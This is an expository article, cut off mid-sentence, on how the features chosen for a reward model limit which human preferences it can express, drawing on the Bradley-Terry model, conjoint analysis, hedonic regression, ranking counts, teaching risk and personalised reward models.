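# How the choice of features limits which human preferences a reward model can express

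## How preferences are turned into weights on features

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to an outcome, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's path across a kitchen, with higher scores for those people prefer. Engineers fit the function to records of what people chose or did, then use it to train a machine or to pick among its possible actions. This is useful because hardly anyone can write a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate way of carrying coffee, but most people can look at two attempts and say which they like better.

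The score depends on features, which are measured or learned properties of the outcome, such as the length of an answer or the distance between a robot's arm and the nearest person. If two outcomes have the same value on every feature, they get the same score, however differently people feel about them. So even before anyone collects comparisons, the choice of features limits which preferences a reward model can express. Economists and market researchers have faced the same limit for decades, because two of their standard methods, conjoint analysis and hedonic regression, also turn preferences into weights on a list of features.

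### What reward models are for

Reward models are best known for their use in training language models. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. In the standard formulation, which *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes, the preferred answer is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the reward model gives each answer a score, which is used to predict the label. The developers then treat the language model as a policy, meaning a rule for producing behaviour, and adjust it to maximize its expected score minus a penalty for drifting far from a reference version. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out both steps, together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

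*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) builds its reward model by adding a linear predictor on top of the last hidden layer of an existing language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It trains the model on human comparisons for a single pass through the data, because longer schedules gave worse results. The paper treats the resulting score as a proxy for the quality of an answer.

Roboticists use reward models to infer a person's goals from demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) includes a simulated scene in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. A simulated human supplies ten demonstrations, and the robot infers the goal behind them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The robot then refines its estimate by offering two paths at a time and asking which is better. Four features matter in this scene: the horizontal distances to the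 laptop and to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which don't affect what the human wants. Features based on irrelevant objects like these are called distractor features.

### The feature map and the linear reward

Write φ(x) for the list of feature values that belongs to an outcome x. The function φ is the feature map. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of the entries in that list:

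R(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Each weight is the change in reward when its feature increases by one unit. For a robot's path, Merker and Bobu's group add up each feature's values across all the steps and apply the same weights to the totals. They note that a designer may write the features by hand, learn them from data, or extract them from a language model that has read a description of the task.

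This form requires the reward to be linear only in the weights, so the features can be nonlinear functions of the measurements. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) shows how a feature map can split one measurement into several segments, each with its own weight, which makes the reward piecewise linear in that measurement. A robot's reward could then rise far more over the first half-metre of distance from a person than over the second. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* also ends with a linear step, where the final hidden layer's output is φ and the linear predictor's weights are w. In that model, training shapes φ as well as w, and nobody specified what the entries of φ mean.

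### From scores to choices

People don't choose with perfect regularity, so a model of choice has to give probabilities. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry rule, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Economists call the same formula the logit. The probability that a person picks outcome B over outcome A is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[R(B) − R(A)]))

where β, the scale, says how consistently choices follow the modelled reward.

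A simplified version of the coffee robot has two features: average distance from the person in metres, and uprightness of the cup from 0 to 1. Their weights are 2 and 5. Path A stays a metre away but tilts the cup, so its features are (1.0, 0.6) and its reward is 2 + 3 = 5. Path B passes at half a metre with the cup level, so its features are (0.5, 1.0) and its reward is 1 + 5 = 6. With β = 1, this one-point difference gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, of being preferred to A.

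One can derive the rule by assuming that a person adds a random error to each option's reward and chooses the option with the larger total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, this gives exactly the logit formula. Gaussian errors give the closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out.

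To fit the model, the analyst takes the recorded choices and the feature values and searches for the weights that make those choices most probable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training of a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the probabilities depend only on these differences, adding 100 to every reward does not change any probability, and a score of 6 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

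The formula makes a stronger assumption about people than its popularity suggests. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from axioms, mainly that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. That derivation needs at least three options. With two, as in a typical RLHF comparison, any rising curve would satisfy the axiom, so the logistic shape needs another justification. With many options, the axiom can produce unreasonable probabilities. In Pitis's example, there are eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases because there are ten of them.

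### Scale, and why choices don't determine it

In the coffee example, raising β to 2 increases the probability of choosing B from 73% to 88%, and lowering β to 0.5 reduces it to 62%. At zero, both options are equally likely. Roboticists call β the inverse temperature or the rationality coefficient and also use it to model demonstrations. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), a large β means the demonstrator almost always takes the best path, and a β of zero means every path is equally likely. Work on language models usually leaves β at 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

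Economists reached the same quantity from the side of the error. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define scale as inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the random term in utility. Since utility has no units, one can multiply everything by the scale, which gives the error a standard size and makes all the weights larger or smaller together. A big error and small weights are two descriptions of the same behaviour. (Notation varies. Li and Xu write σ for the spread of the error, so their σ is 1/β.)

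Choices alone therefore can't separate β from w. Weights of 2 and 5 with β = 1 predict exactly the same choices as weights of 4 and 10 with β = 0.5, so more comparisons can't tell them apart. Only the product of β and w can be estimated. Pitis concludes that in RLHF, the size of the learned rewards and the strength of the penalty for drifting matter only through their ratio, so a developer doesn't need to tune both.

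A convention can give β and the weights unique values. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so the fitted products 2 and 5 become weights of 2/7 and 5/7 with β = 7. The convention adds no information about the person. Measuring β requires a calibration reward, meaning a case where the true reward is already known.

The ratio of the weights does not depend on any convention, so uprightness counts two and a half times as much per unit as distance, whatever the value of β. Comparisons between people are much less reliable. If one person's fitted weights are all half the size of another's, that person may care less about everything in the model or may just choose less consistently.

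Hess and Train describe scale as reflecting the influence of factors outside the model relative to those inside it, so it depends on which features the model includes. If someone's choices depend mostly on things the analyst left out, everything the analyst put in will get small weights. "Rationality" is therefore a poor description of what β measures, because a low value can come from a careless person or from a careful one whose reasons are missing from φ.

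### Conjoint analysis and hedonic regression

The standard source in economics for the idea that people value features rather than whole goods is an article Kelvin Lancaster published in 1966. *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976, reprint) assumes that goods have characteristics in fixed proportions and that people have preferences over these characteristics. Two methods for measuring such preferences came into use in the following decade.

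Conjoint analysis is an experimental technique for measuring preferences. It grew out of mathematical psychology, and Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought it to marketing in 1971. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, called their paper a first attempt to explore the technique for market research and counted hundreds of applications since.

The researcher lists the attributes of a product and a few levels for each, combines them into profiles, and asks people to rate, rank or choose among them. Five attributes with four levels each give 1,024 profiles, far too many for a questionnaire. The textbook chapter *Preference Measurement* explains the usual remedy, a fractional factorial design, which uses a subset of profiles chosen so that the attributes vary independently and the analyst can estimate each one's contribution separately. The estimated weight of an attribute level is called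 its part-worth. When people choose among profiles, the statistical model is again the logit, which Li and Xu list as a special case of their own model where the feature map is just the attributes coded as zeros and ones.

If price is one of the attributes, part-worths can be converted into money. Suppose a study of rented flats finds a part-worth of 0.6 for a balcony and −0.4 for each extra $100 of monthly rent. The tenant's willingness to pay for the balcony is then 0.6/0.4 × $100 = $150 a month. If the tenant had chosen half as consistently, the part-worths would have been 0.3 and −0.2, and the willingness to pay would still be $150. Scale cancels in the ratio as long as it is the same in the numerator and denominator, so willingness to pay often varies less across people than raw part-worths do. However, Carson (2019) showed that the correct standard error of this ratio is undefined,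 because the estimate always leaves some possibility that the true price weight is arbitrarily close to zero.

Hedonic regression uses market prices instead of a questionnaire. The analyst regresses the sale prices of differentiated products, most often houses, on the products' characteristics. Frederick Waugh tried something close to this in the 1920s, but the theory economists now use comes from Rosen's *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974). Rosen defines the implicit price of a characteristic as the part of a product's price that goes with it, such as how much more buyers pay for a house with slightly cleaner air, all else equal. *Best Practices for Using Hedonic Property Value Models* (Bishop, Kuminoff and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in three steps. The analyst first estimates price as a function of everything recorded about the house and its surroundings, then takes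 the slope of that function with respect to air quality, and finally interprets the slope at each buyer's house as what that buyer would pay for a little more clean air.

| | Data | What the analyst fits | Name for a weight | Who chooses the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | Choices between pairs of outcomes, or demonstrations | A score for outcomes | Weight | A designer lists them, or a network learns them |
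| Conjoint analysis | Ratings, rankings or choices among designed profiles | A person's or a group's utility | Part-worth | The researcher, before the survey |
| Hedonic regression | Sale prices and recorded characteristics | A market's price function | Implicit price | The analyst, from what the records hold |

These methods are similar partly because the later ones developed from the earlier ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces a line from Daniel McFadden's logit model of the 1970s, through models of choices made over time, to inverse reinforcement learning and then to the methods that now train language models on preferences.

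### Where the analogy is weak

In Rosen's model of hedonic prices, each buyer has a curve of bids and each seller a curve of offers, and the observed price function touches both wherever a sale takes place, so the implicit price of an extra bathroom depends on builders' costs as well as buyers' tastes. At the house a buyer chose, the slope of the price function equals the value that buyer places on a small change in the feature. Elsewhere, the slope does not show what that buyer would pay, and Rosen concluded that implicit prices "reveal little about underlying supply and demand functions". The price function would trace out buyers' common valuation if they were all identical, but buyers in real housing markets differ. Findings about the regression itself, such as the effect of leaving out a variable, therefore apply to reward models much better than findings about the size of a particular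 price.

The other difference is how the weights are used after fitting. Market researchers sometimes optimise with part-worths, and Green mentions their use in designing whole product lines. But *Preference Measurement* advises studying only levels that the firm could offer and the buyer might plausibly meet, since part-worths have no support outside the studied range. Language model training isn't confined to a studied range in this way. It searches for the outputs that score highest, which may be unlike anything people compared, although the penalty for drifting limits the search somewhat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that comparisons determine reward differences only over the range they covered, and partly for this reason it declines to treat a learned reward as a measure of welfare. A wrong weight may barely affect forecasts while two features move together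 in the data, but it can do a lot of damage once training pushes them apart.

### Omitted features and unseen features

A feature can drop out between a person's values and a fitted weight in two quite different places.

An omitted feature is a property that people care about but the feature map does not contain. Suppose the coffee robot's φ records distance to the person and uprightness of the cup, but nothing about the laptop, which the demonstrator steers around. The behaviour reflects a preference about the laptop, but the model has no feature to represent it. Some of the effect appears as noise and lowers β, and some may change the weights of other features. Kuminoff, Parmeter and Pope (2010), in *Which Hedonic Models Can We Trust*, give the example of a house-price study with no data on crime: if smoky districts also tend to have more crime, the regression will overstate what people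 pay for clean air.

An unseen feature is one that the person could not perceive, or did not attend to, when choosing. Suppose someone compares two films of the robot arm shot from directly overhead and can't tell how far the cup tilted. Even if the robot measured the tilt exactly and φ includes it, the person's answer holds no information about it unless they guessed it from something else in the picture. Valuations inferred from house prices have the same weakness. Bishop and colleagues assume that buyers are fully informed when they read implicit prices as valuations, and they advise analysts to study amenities that prospective buyers can observe. Merker and colleagues build inattention into the choice rule by giving every feature its own β. Setting a feature's β to zero removes it from the rule, so the person chooses "as if that feature did not exist".

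A feature can be missing from the model or hidden from the person making the choices. Both problems can occur together, as when a conjoint profile omits an attribute that buyers care about, but they need different fixes. Adding crime rates to a house-price regression can help because buyers had already reacted to crime. Someone who watches a cup of coffee being carried on overhead film needs a side view, which a better tilt sensor doesn't provide. Until they have that view, a fitted weight near zero on uprightness could mean that they don't mind spilt coffee or that they never saw it spill.

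## Which preferences a given set of features can express

More comparisons make the estimated weights of a reward model more precise, but they don't add to the preferences the weights can represent. Even with unlimited data, attentive raters and no recording errors, the model would still be unable to represent some preferences.

### Aliasing

Aliasing occurs when two outcomes that people value differently have the same value for every feature. Suppose the coffee robot records only distance and uprightness. Two paths both stay one metre from the person and keep the cup at an uprightness of 0.9, but one passes over an open laptop and the other goes around it. Both have the features (1.0, 0.9), so with the earlier weights of 2 and 5 both get a reward of 6.5. Other weights would change both rewards equally. A neural network applied to the same two features would also score the paths the same,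 since a function has only one output for each input.

The detour and the alternative have the same value for every feature, so the model gives the detour a probability of 50% even if everyone chooses it, however often they repeat the choice. For the same reason, these comparisons don't change the weights.

Giving two outcomes the same features is useful when nobody cares about the difference. A good feature map for this robot ignores where the apple lies on the table, so the model doesn't have to learn that its position doesn't matter. Knowing which differences are safe to ignore is hard. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes any finite feature set as a truncation of the infinite collection of functions that would span every possible reward. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) gives an example from driving, where features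 such as collision avoidance and speed may describe acceptable driving in general but miss how individual drivers' tastes differ.

Two outcomes rarely have exactly the same learned features, but their features can be close enough to cause the same problem. In a linear reward model, the difference in reward between two outcomes is at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between their feature vectors. If two answers are 0.01 apart in feature space, a reward difference of one point requires a weight vector of length at least 100, which would also magnify every small, meaningless difference in the same direction.

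### Features that interact

A reward can also fail when no information is missing. Suppose someone wants a reminder about a dentist's appointment by text or call, but finds getting both annoying. The features are φ₁ = 1 if the assistant sends a text and φ₂ = 1 if it calls. Either reminder alone must beat no reminder, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must both be positive. But then the reward for both reminders, w₁ + w₂, is larger than either weight, so an assistant that maximizes the reward will both text and call.

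A weighted sum gives a call the same value whether or not the assistant has already sent a text, even though the call is worth less after a text. It makes the opposite error with a pair of shoes, where the left one is worth almost nothing without the right.

Adding the product φ₃ = φ₁φ₂ as a feature fixes this. It equals 1 only when the assistant gives both reminders. With weights of 2, 2 and −3, giving no reminder scores 0, giving either one alone scores 2, and giving both scores 1. The reward is still linear in its weights, so the fitting procedure stays the same. However, ten features have 45 pairwise products and thirteen have 78, before counting combinations of three, so designers usually have to guess which interactions matter. Products also can't add information missing from the original features, so the coffee robot can't learn that a tilted cup is worse near the laptop if φ has no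 entry for the laptop.

Some preferences are about the whole object. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), which proposes asking people about individual features as well as complete options, describes someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't care about bounciness, colour or size. That person would truthfully report no preference on each feature, and a reward built from those answers would score the two balls equally. A designer who anticipated this preference could capture it by adding a feature for "is a football".

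### Counting the rankings

One can measure how restrictive a feature set is by counting the rankings it allows. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) considers an art judge who scores paintings by a weighted average of numerical attributes, and asks how many rankings the judge could produce by changing the weights.

Four paintings have 24 possible rankings. With one attribute, the judge can produce only two of them, highest to lowest on that attribute and the reverse. With two attributes, each choice of weights is a point on a plane. For each pair of paintings, a line through the origin separates the weights that favour one from the weights that favour the other. Four paintings form six pairs, so there are six lines, which cut the plane into 12 wedges. All the weights within a wedge give the same ranking, so the judge can produce 12 rankings. With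 three attributes, the judge can produce all 24.

In general, if Q(n, d) is the number of rankings of n outcomes with d features, then

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n·Q(n, d − 1)

starting from Q(n, 1) = Q(2, d) = 2. A new outcome forms n new pairs with the existing ones, and the boundary for each pair cuts Q(n, d − 1) of the existing regions in two.

| Outcomes | All rankings | With one feature | With two | With three |
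|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 20 | 72 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 |

Every ranking of n outcomes is possible once there are n − 1 features. These counts assume that the outcomes are in general position, meaning that they don't line up in some special way. The four reminder options do line up, because they sit at the corners of a square. Opposite sides are parallel, so the six pairs share only four boundary lines and allow eight rankings. Cover defines general position as having no three points on a line, no four in a plane and so on, which doesn't exclude squares, so it is safer to read 12 as a maximum. The product feature moves the "both" option out of the plane of the other three, which makes all 24 rankings possible.

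A linear reward can never make a compromise the unique best option when the extremes around it are also available. For example, if one painting's attributes place it inside the triangle formed by three others, no choice of weights can rank it first or last. The same limit applies with a single feature. If length L is the only feature, the reward can't express a preference for answers of about 300 words, because either the longest or the shortest answer will score highest. Adding L² as a second feature makes this preference expressible, because the reward can then be −L² + 600L, which is highest at 300 words.

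Rewards based on distance from an ideal point can allow more rankings than weighted sums of the same number of measurements. *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the maximum number of rankings, based on a 1977 theorem by Good and Tideman. For four outcomes, the formulas give 7 rankings in one dimension, 18 in two and 24 in three, compared with 2, 12 and 24 for weighted sums.

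The benefit of this restriction is that there is less to learn. Identifying one of 90 rankings takes at least seven yes-or-no answers, compared with at least 22 for one of 3,628,800. For distance-based rewards, *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) shows that the number of rankings grows roughly as n²ᵈ/(2ᵈd!), far more slowly than n!. A designer who adds features to express more preferences will usually need more comparisons to find the right one.

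The number of features probably doesn't limit large neural networks, because they have so many. With 4,096 numbers per answer, a linear reward could in principle put 4,097 answers in any order. Search engines that represent queries and documents as vectors have the same geometry, with the query supplying the weights. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) examines how many dimensions such a system needs for every query to score its relevant documents above the rest. If any gap in score is enough, however small, the number of dimensions needed to retrieve every possible set of k documents depends only on k. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) gives a lower bound for gaps of at least m, log(n choose k)/log(1 + 1/m), which also depends on the number of documents n. For pairs from a million documents and a gap of at least 0.1, the bound is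 12 dimensions. This is small by current standards, so for a large network it matters more whether the features contain the property people care about and separate it clearly.

### Teaching risk

When the features cannot express a ranking, the resulting loss may be large or almost zero. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) put an upper limit on this loss in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. In their model, a teacher demonstrates a task to a learner, such as a robot or a person. The task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another with certain probabilities, and a reward for each state. The true reward of a state s is w∗·φ(s), where the weight vector w∗ has length one.

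The learner observes Aφ(s) rather than φ(s). Haug's group call the matrix A the learner's worldview. The simplest A keeps some features and deletes the others, but A could also combine features, for example by passing on only the sum of two of them. The kernel of A is the set of vectors that A maps to zero. If the features of two outcomes differ by a vector in the kernel, the learner can't distinguish the outcomes.

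Teaching risk, written ρ, is the largest value of w∗·v among vectors v of length at most one in the kernel. Equivalently, it is the length of the part of w∗ that lies in the kernel. It is 0 when the learner can observe everything that matters to the reward and 1 when it can observe none of it.

To see why this number limits the damage, write μ(π) for the average feature totals that a policy π collects, with later steps counting for less according to a discount factor γ. The true value of the policy is w∗·μ(π). Suppose that the learner imitates the teacher perfectly as far as it can tell. The difference between their feature totals must then lie in the kernel, so the difference in true value is at most ρ times the length of that vector. Theorem 1 extends this to imperfect imitation. If the learner's observed totals are within ε of the teacher's, then

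difference in true value < ε/σ(A) + ρ·D

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches or shrinks a vector perpendicular to the kernel. The proof splits the difference in totals into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part is at most ε/σ(A) long and w∗ has length one, so it contributes no more than that. The invisible part is at most D long, and only the component of w∗ in the kernel affects it, so it contributes at most ρD.

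Suppose w∗ = (0.8, 0.6) and the learner observes only the first feature. Then A = (1 0), the kernel contains every vector of the form (0, t), and the teaching risk is 0.6. If D is 10 and the learner matches the teacher to within 0.5, the loss is at most 6.5 by the theorem. Better imitation can remove the 0.5, but the other 6 remains until the learner can observe the second feature.

Teaching risk is harder to interpret because it depends on the features' units. Recording the hidden feature in units ten times smaller multiplies its values by ten and reduces its weight to 0.06. After rescaling w∗ to length one, the risk is only about 0.07, although nobody's preferences have changed, and D grows to compensate. Two teaching risks are therefore comparable only if they use the same sensible scale for the features.

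### A perfect demonstration that teaches the worst policy

Haug and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a row of five cells. The rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right (before scaling w∗ to length one). Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. The learner observes only whether the agent is in the middle cell, where the reward is zero, so all of w∗ lies in the kernel and the teaching risk is 1.

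The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, while its mirror image goes left and alternates between the first two. Both visit the middle cell equally often, so a learner trained on flawless demonstrations of the best policy may learn the mirror image and still match everything it observed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy has a value of about 6.2 and its mirror image about −6.2, the lowest possible here.

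A teacher who knows that the learner can't tell the two sides apart can make the learner's worst case much less bad by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. If the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between it and the cell to its right, the learner may still copy the mirror image, but the demonstrated policy is worth about 2.1 and its mirror image about −2.1. The learner still can't find out which side is better from any number of demonstrations.

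Ordinary cases are usually milder than the worst case. The paper's larger experiments used a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks, each with its own feature and a random reward. For every number of observed dimensions from 1 to 100, the researchers drew five random worldviews and trained a learner to imitate an optimal policy. The learner often performed well even when teaching risk was fairly large, and its performance varied less as the risk fell. Haug's group describe their bound as overly conservative in general. High risk did less harm when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones, because the learner then needed to know about only one good area, even if it was far away. Teaching risk can also help a teacher choose which feature to reveal next.

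### When the best policy still looks best

Proposition 1 in the same paper gives a more pessimistic result. It states that if the teaching risk is above zero, meaning the learner can't observe some feature that matters, then a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner could build from the features it does observe. But this conclusion depends heavily on the proof's assumption that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary.

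Suppose the achievable totals fill a disc of radius 10 centred on the origin. With w∗ = (0.8, 0.6), the best point is (8, 6), which is worth 10. A learner that observes and values only the first feature would choose (10, 0), which is worth 8 under w∗. On a smooth boundary, each point is best for only one direction of the weights, so removing part of w∗ always moves the optimum.

A decision process with finitely many states and actions has no such boundary. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the frequencies with which policies visit states and take actions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. It also proves that every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Feature totals are a linear function of these frequencies, so they form a polytope too. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward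 Planning* (2026) describes the same structure for tasks with a fixed number of steps. A corner can be the best point for a range of weights.

For example, three deterministic policies could lie at the corners of a triangle, with feature totals of (0, 0), (4, 10) and (10, 6) and true values of 0, 9.2 and 11.6. A learner using only the first feature would score them 0, 4 and 10, and would correctly choose the third. The teaching risk is still 0.6, but the learner loses no true value by missing the second feature. Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1 requires a smooth boundary, so it doesn't strictly apply to their model, which has finitely many states, but Theorem 1 doesn't have this requirement.

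Their Theorem 2 doesn't require it either. It shows that, under some reward on the observed features, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy by at most D·‖A‖·ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In the disc example, this bound is 15 and the actual shortfall is 2.

The corner may no longer protect the learner when new options appear. If a fourth policy with totals of (11, −5) became available, the learner would prefer it for its score of 11, although its true value is 5.8. A reward model that omits a feature may therefore work well until an optimiser finds a behaviour that nobody had considered.

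### One reward for many people

The discussion so far has assumed one person with one set of preferences, but developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward to them. If two people value the same answer differently, no function of the answer alone can match both. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following or the day of the week.

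One example in the paper is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. To put numbers on this, suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the fitted reward favours leaving it out. If the minority gains only 3 points, the average becomes −0.2 and leaving it out is right, yet the comparisons are the same. Theorem 3.4 in the paper shows more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average value when some context is hidden.

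The paper also shows that the standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks options in such cases by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats another. This result assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and no restriction on the form of the reward. Borda count measures how often people prefer an option and gives little information about how much they care. The ranking still agrees with average value if the hidden context makes people's valuations vary independently and in the same way for every option, without an unusual distribution.

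When the same person answers repeatedly, inconsistent choices help show how strong their preference is, since a person with a weak preference will sometimes choose the other option. In pooled data, however, a split vote could come from many people with weak preferences or from two groups with strong and opposite ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the ranking by average reward cannot be learned without information about the annotators, even with only two types of user. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds that fitting a single utility to a varied population gives a biased estimate of that population's preferences. The remedies require extra data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies asking the same user about the same pair several times, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous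 Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to answer as a signal of how strongly they feel.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters judged half of its pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all the pairs has no input recording which criterion the raters used. The researchers trained models that output a mean and a variance for each answer, and calculated the share of variation in value that the answer explained. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined.

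They also checked how often standard reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The rate was 52.4% after training on helpfulness alone, 3.7% on harmlessness alone and 25.1% on both. For models trained on both, scoring each answer by a pessimistic estimate of its value lowered the rate to 13.4% and reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. A model can therefore respond to signs of disagreement without data on its cause, but a low share of explained variation doesn't show which feature is missing.

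Pooling people's preferences can produce a ranking that no linear reward can express, even when each person's preferences are linear in the same features. Suppose three flatmates are choosing a paint colour, which they describe by brightness and warmth relative to a neutral grey at (0, 0). The other colours are at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3), and the flatmates' weights are (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). Each flatmate gives 6 to a different favourite, −3 to the other two colours and 0 to grey. In a vote between grey and any other colour, grey wins two to one. But grey lies inside the triangle formed by the others, so by Cover's argument no linear reward can rank it first.

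*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of problem "linear social choice" and shows that Bradley–Terry fitting fails basic axioms for combining preferences. The best-fitting linear reward can even violate Pareto optimality, which requires that A rank above B if everyone prefers A to B (*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, 2026). This failure comes from the fitting method, since an average of everyone's weight vectors is also a linear reward and would agree with every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns linear rewards with fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry fit.

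### Personal weights on shared features

Adding the rater's identity to the feature list as one more term in the sum would change nothing. The same person judges both answers, so the term cancels when the model subtracts one reward from the other. Identity has to interact with the other features, and the simplest way to arrange this is to give each person h a separate weight vector while everyone shares the same feature map:

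R_h(x) = w_h·φ(x)

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train φ and the weights together on comparisons labelled with anonymous rater numbers. For a new person, they freeze φ and fit only that person's weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression and needs few examples.

One test used artificial raters with known preferences. Each rater either liked or disliked each of 13 features of an answer, including its length and its number of adverbs, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters. These raters labelled about 61,000 training pairs. The model had no access to the 13 features, so it had to learn its own. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices.

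Results from a second model show why it matters to record which rater made each comparison. This model also fitted personal weights to each new rater, but its features came from a reward model trained without rater IDs. It did no better than a model with no personalisation. Training on pooled comparisons had apparently failed to preserve the features on which raters disagreed, and reweighting couldn't recover them.

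The number of raters matters too. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, even with infinitely many comparisons from each. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is tightest with one comparison per rater. But one comparison isn't enough to learn a rater's weights, so in practice a developer has to balance the variety of raters against the number of comparisons from each.

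Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same design in *LoRe*. They start with a pretrained reward model that represents each answer by 4,096 numbers, and keep that representation fixed. They then learn a small set of basis rewards, each a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, and give each user their own mixture of them. They chose the number of basis rewards, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. The table compares LoRe's accuracy for users absent from training with that of a single shared reward fitted to the same 4,096 numbers.

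| Dataset | New users | Comparisons from each | Shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 20 annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 643 participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PRISM result is the most impressive because its participants are real people from many countries, and each supplied very little data. The gain on Reddit summaries is small. The simulated users in PersonalLLM suit the method unusually well because their preferences are mixtures of ten existing reward models.

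Barreto's artificial raters are similarly limited. The new ones combine likes and dislikes in new ways, but they care about the same 13 properties as the raters in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that personal weights can handle new combinations of these properties, but it doesn't test whether they can handle a property that no earlier rater cared about. Personal weights can produce only rewards in the span of the shared features, meaning those built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features. Aliased outcomes therefore stay aliased for every user.

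LoRe further limits which preferences it can express by requiring each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. A user's reward can be any weighted average of the basis rewards, but it can't reverse one of them. If every basis reward scores a long answer above a short one, every user's reward does too, even for a user who chose the shorter answer in every comparison.

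## How the value of an omitted feature is credited to correlated ones

If raters care about accuracy but a reward model's only feature is length, accuracy will still influence their choices. When longer answers tend to be more accurate, training raises the weight on length to account for part of this influence. Even with consistent raters and unlimited data, that weight can then be positive when raters actually prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers.

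### The omitted-variable formula

For a pair of chatbot answers, write L for the difference in length, in hundreds of words, and A for the difference in accuracy, in points on some scale. The true difference in reward is

ΔR = w_L·L + w_A·A

The model doesn't record A. But in any collection of answers, there is a straight line that best predicts A from L:

A = δ·L + v

The slope δ is the number of points by which accuracy rises, on average, for each extra hundred words. The remainder v is the part of accuracy that this line doesn't predict, and it is uncorrelated with L. Substituting the line into the true reward gives

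ΔR = (w_L + w_A·δ)·L + w_A·v

With enough data, a regression of reward on length alone will find the weight in brackets. In general,

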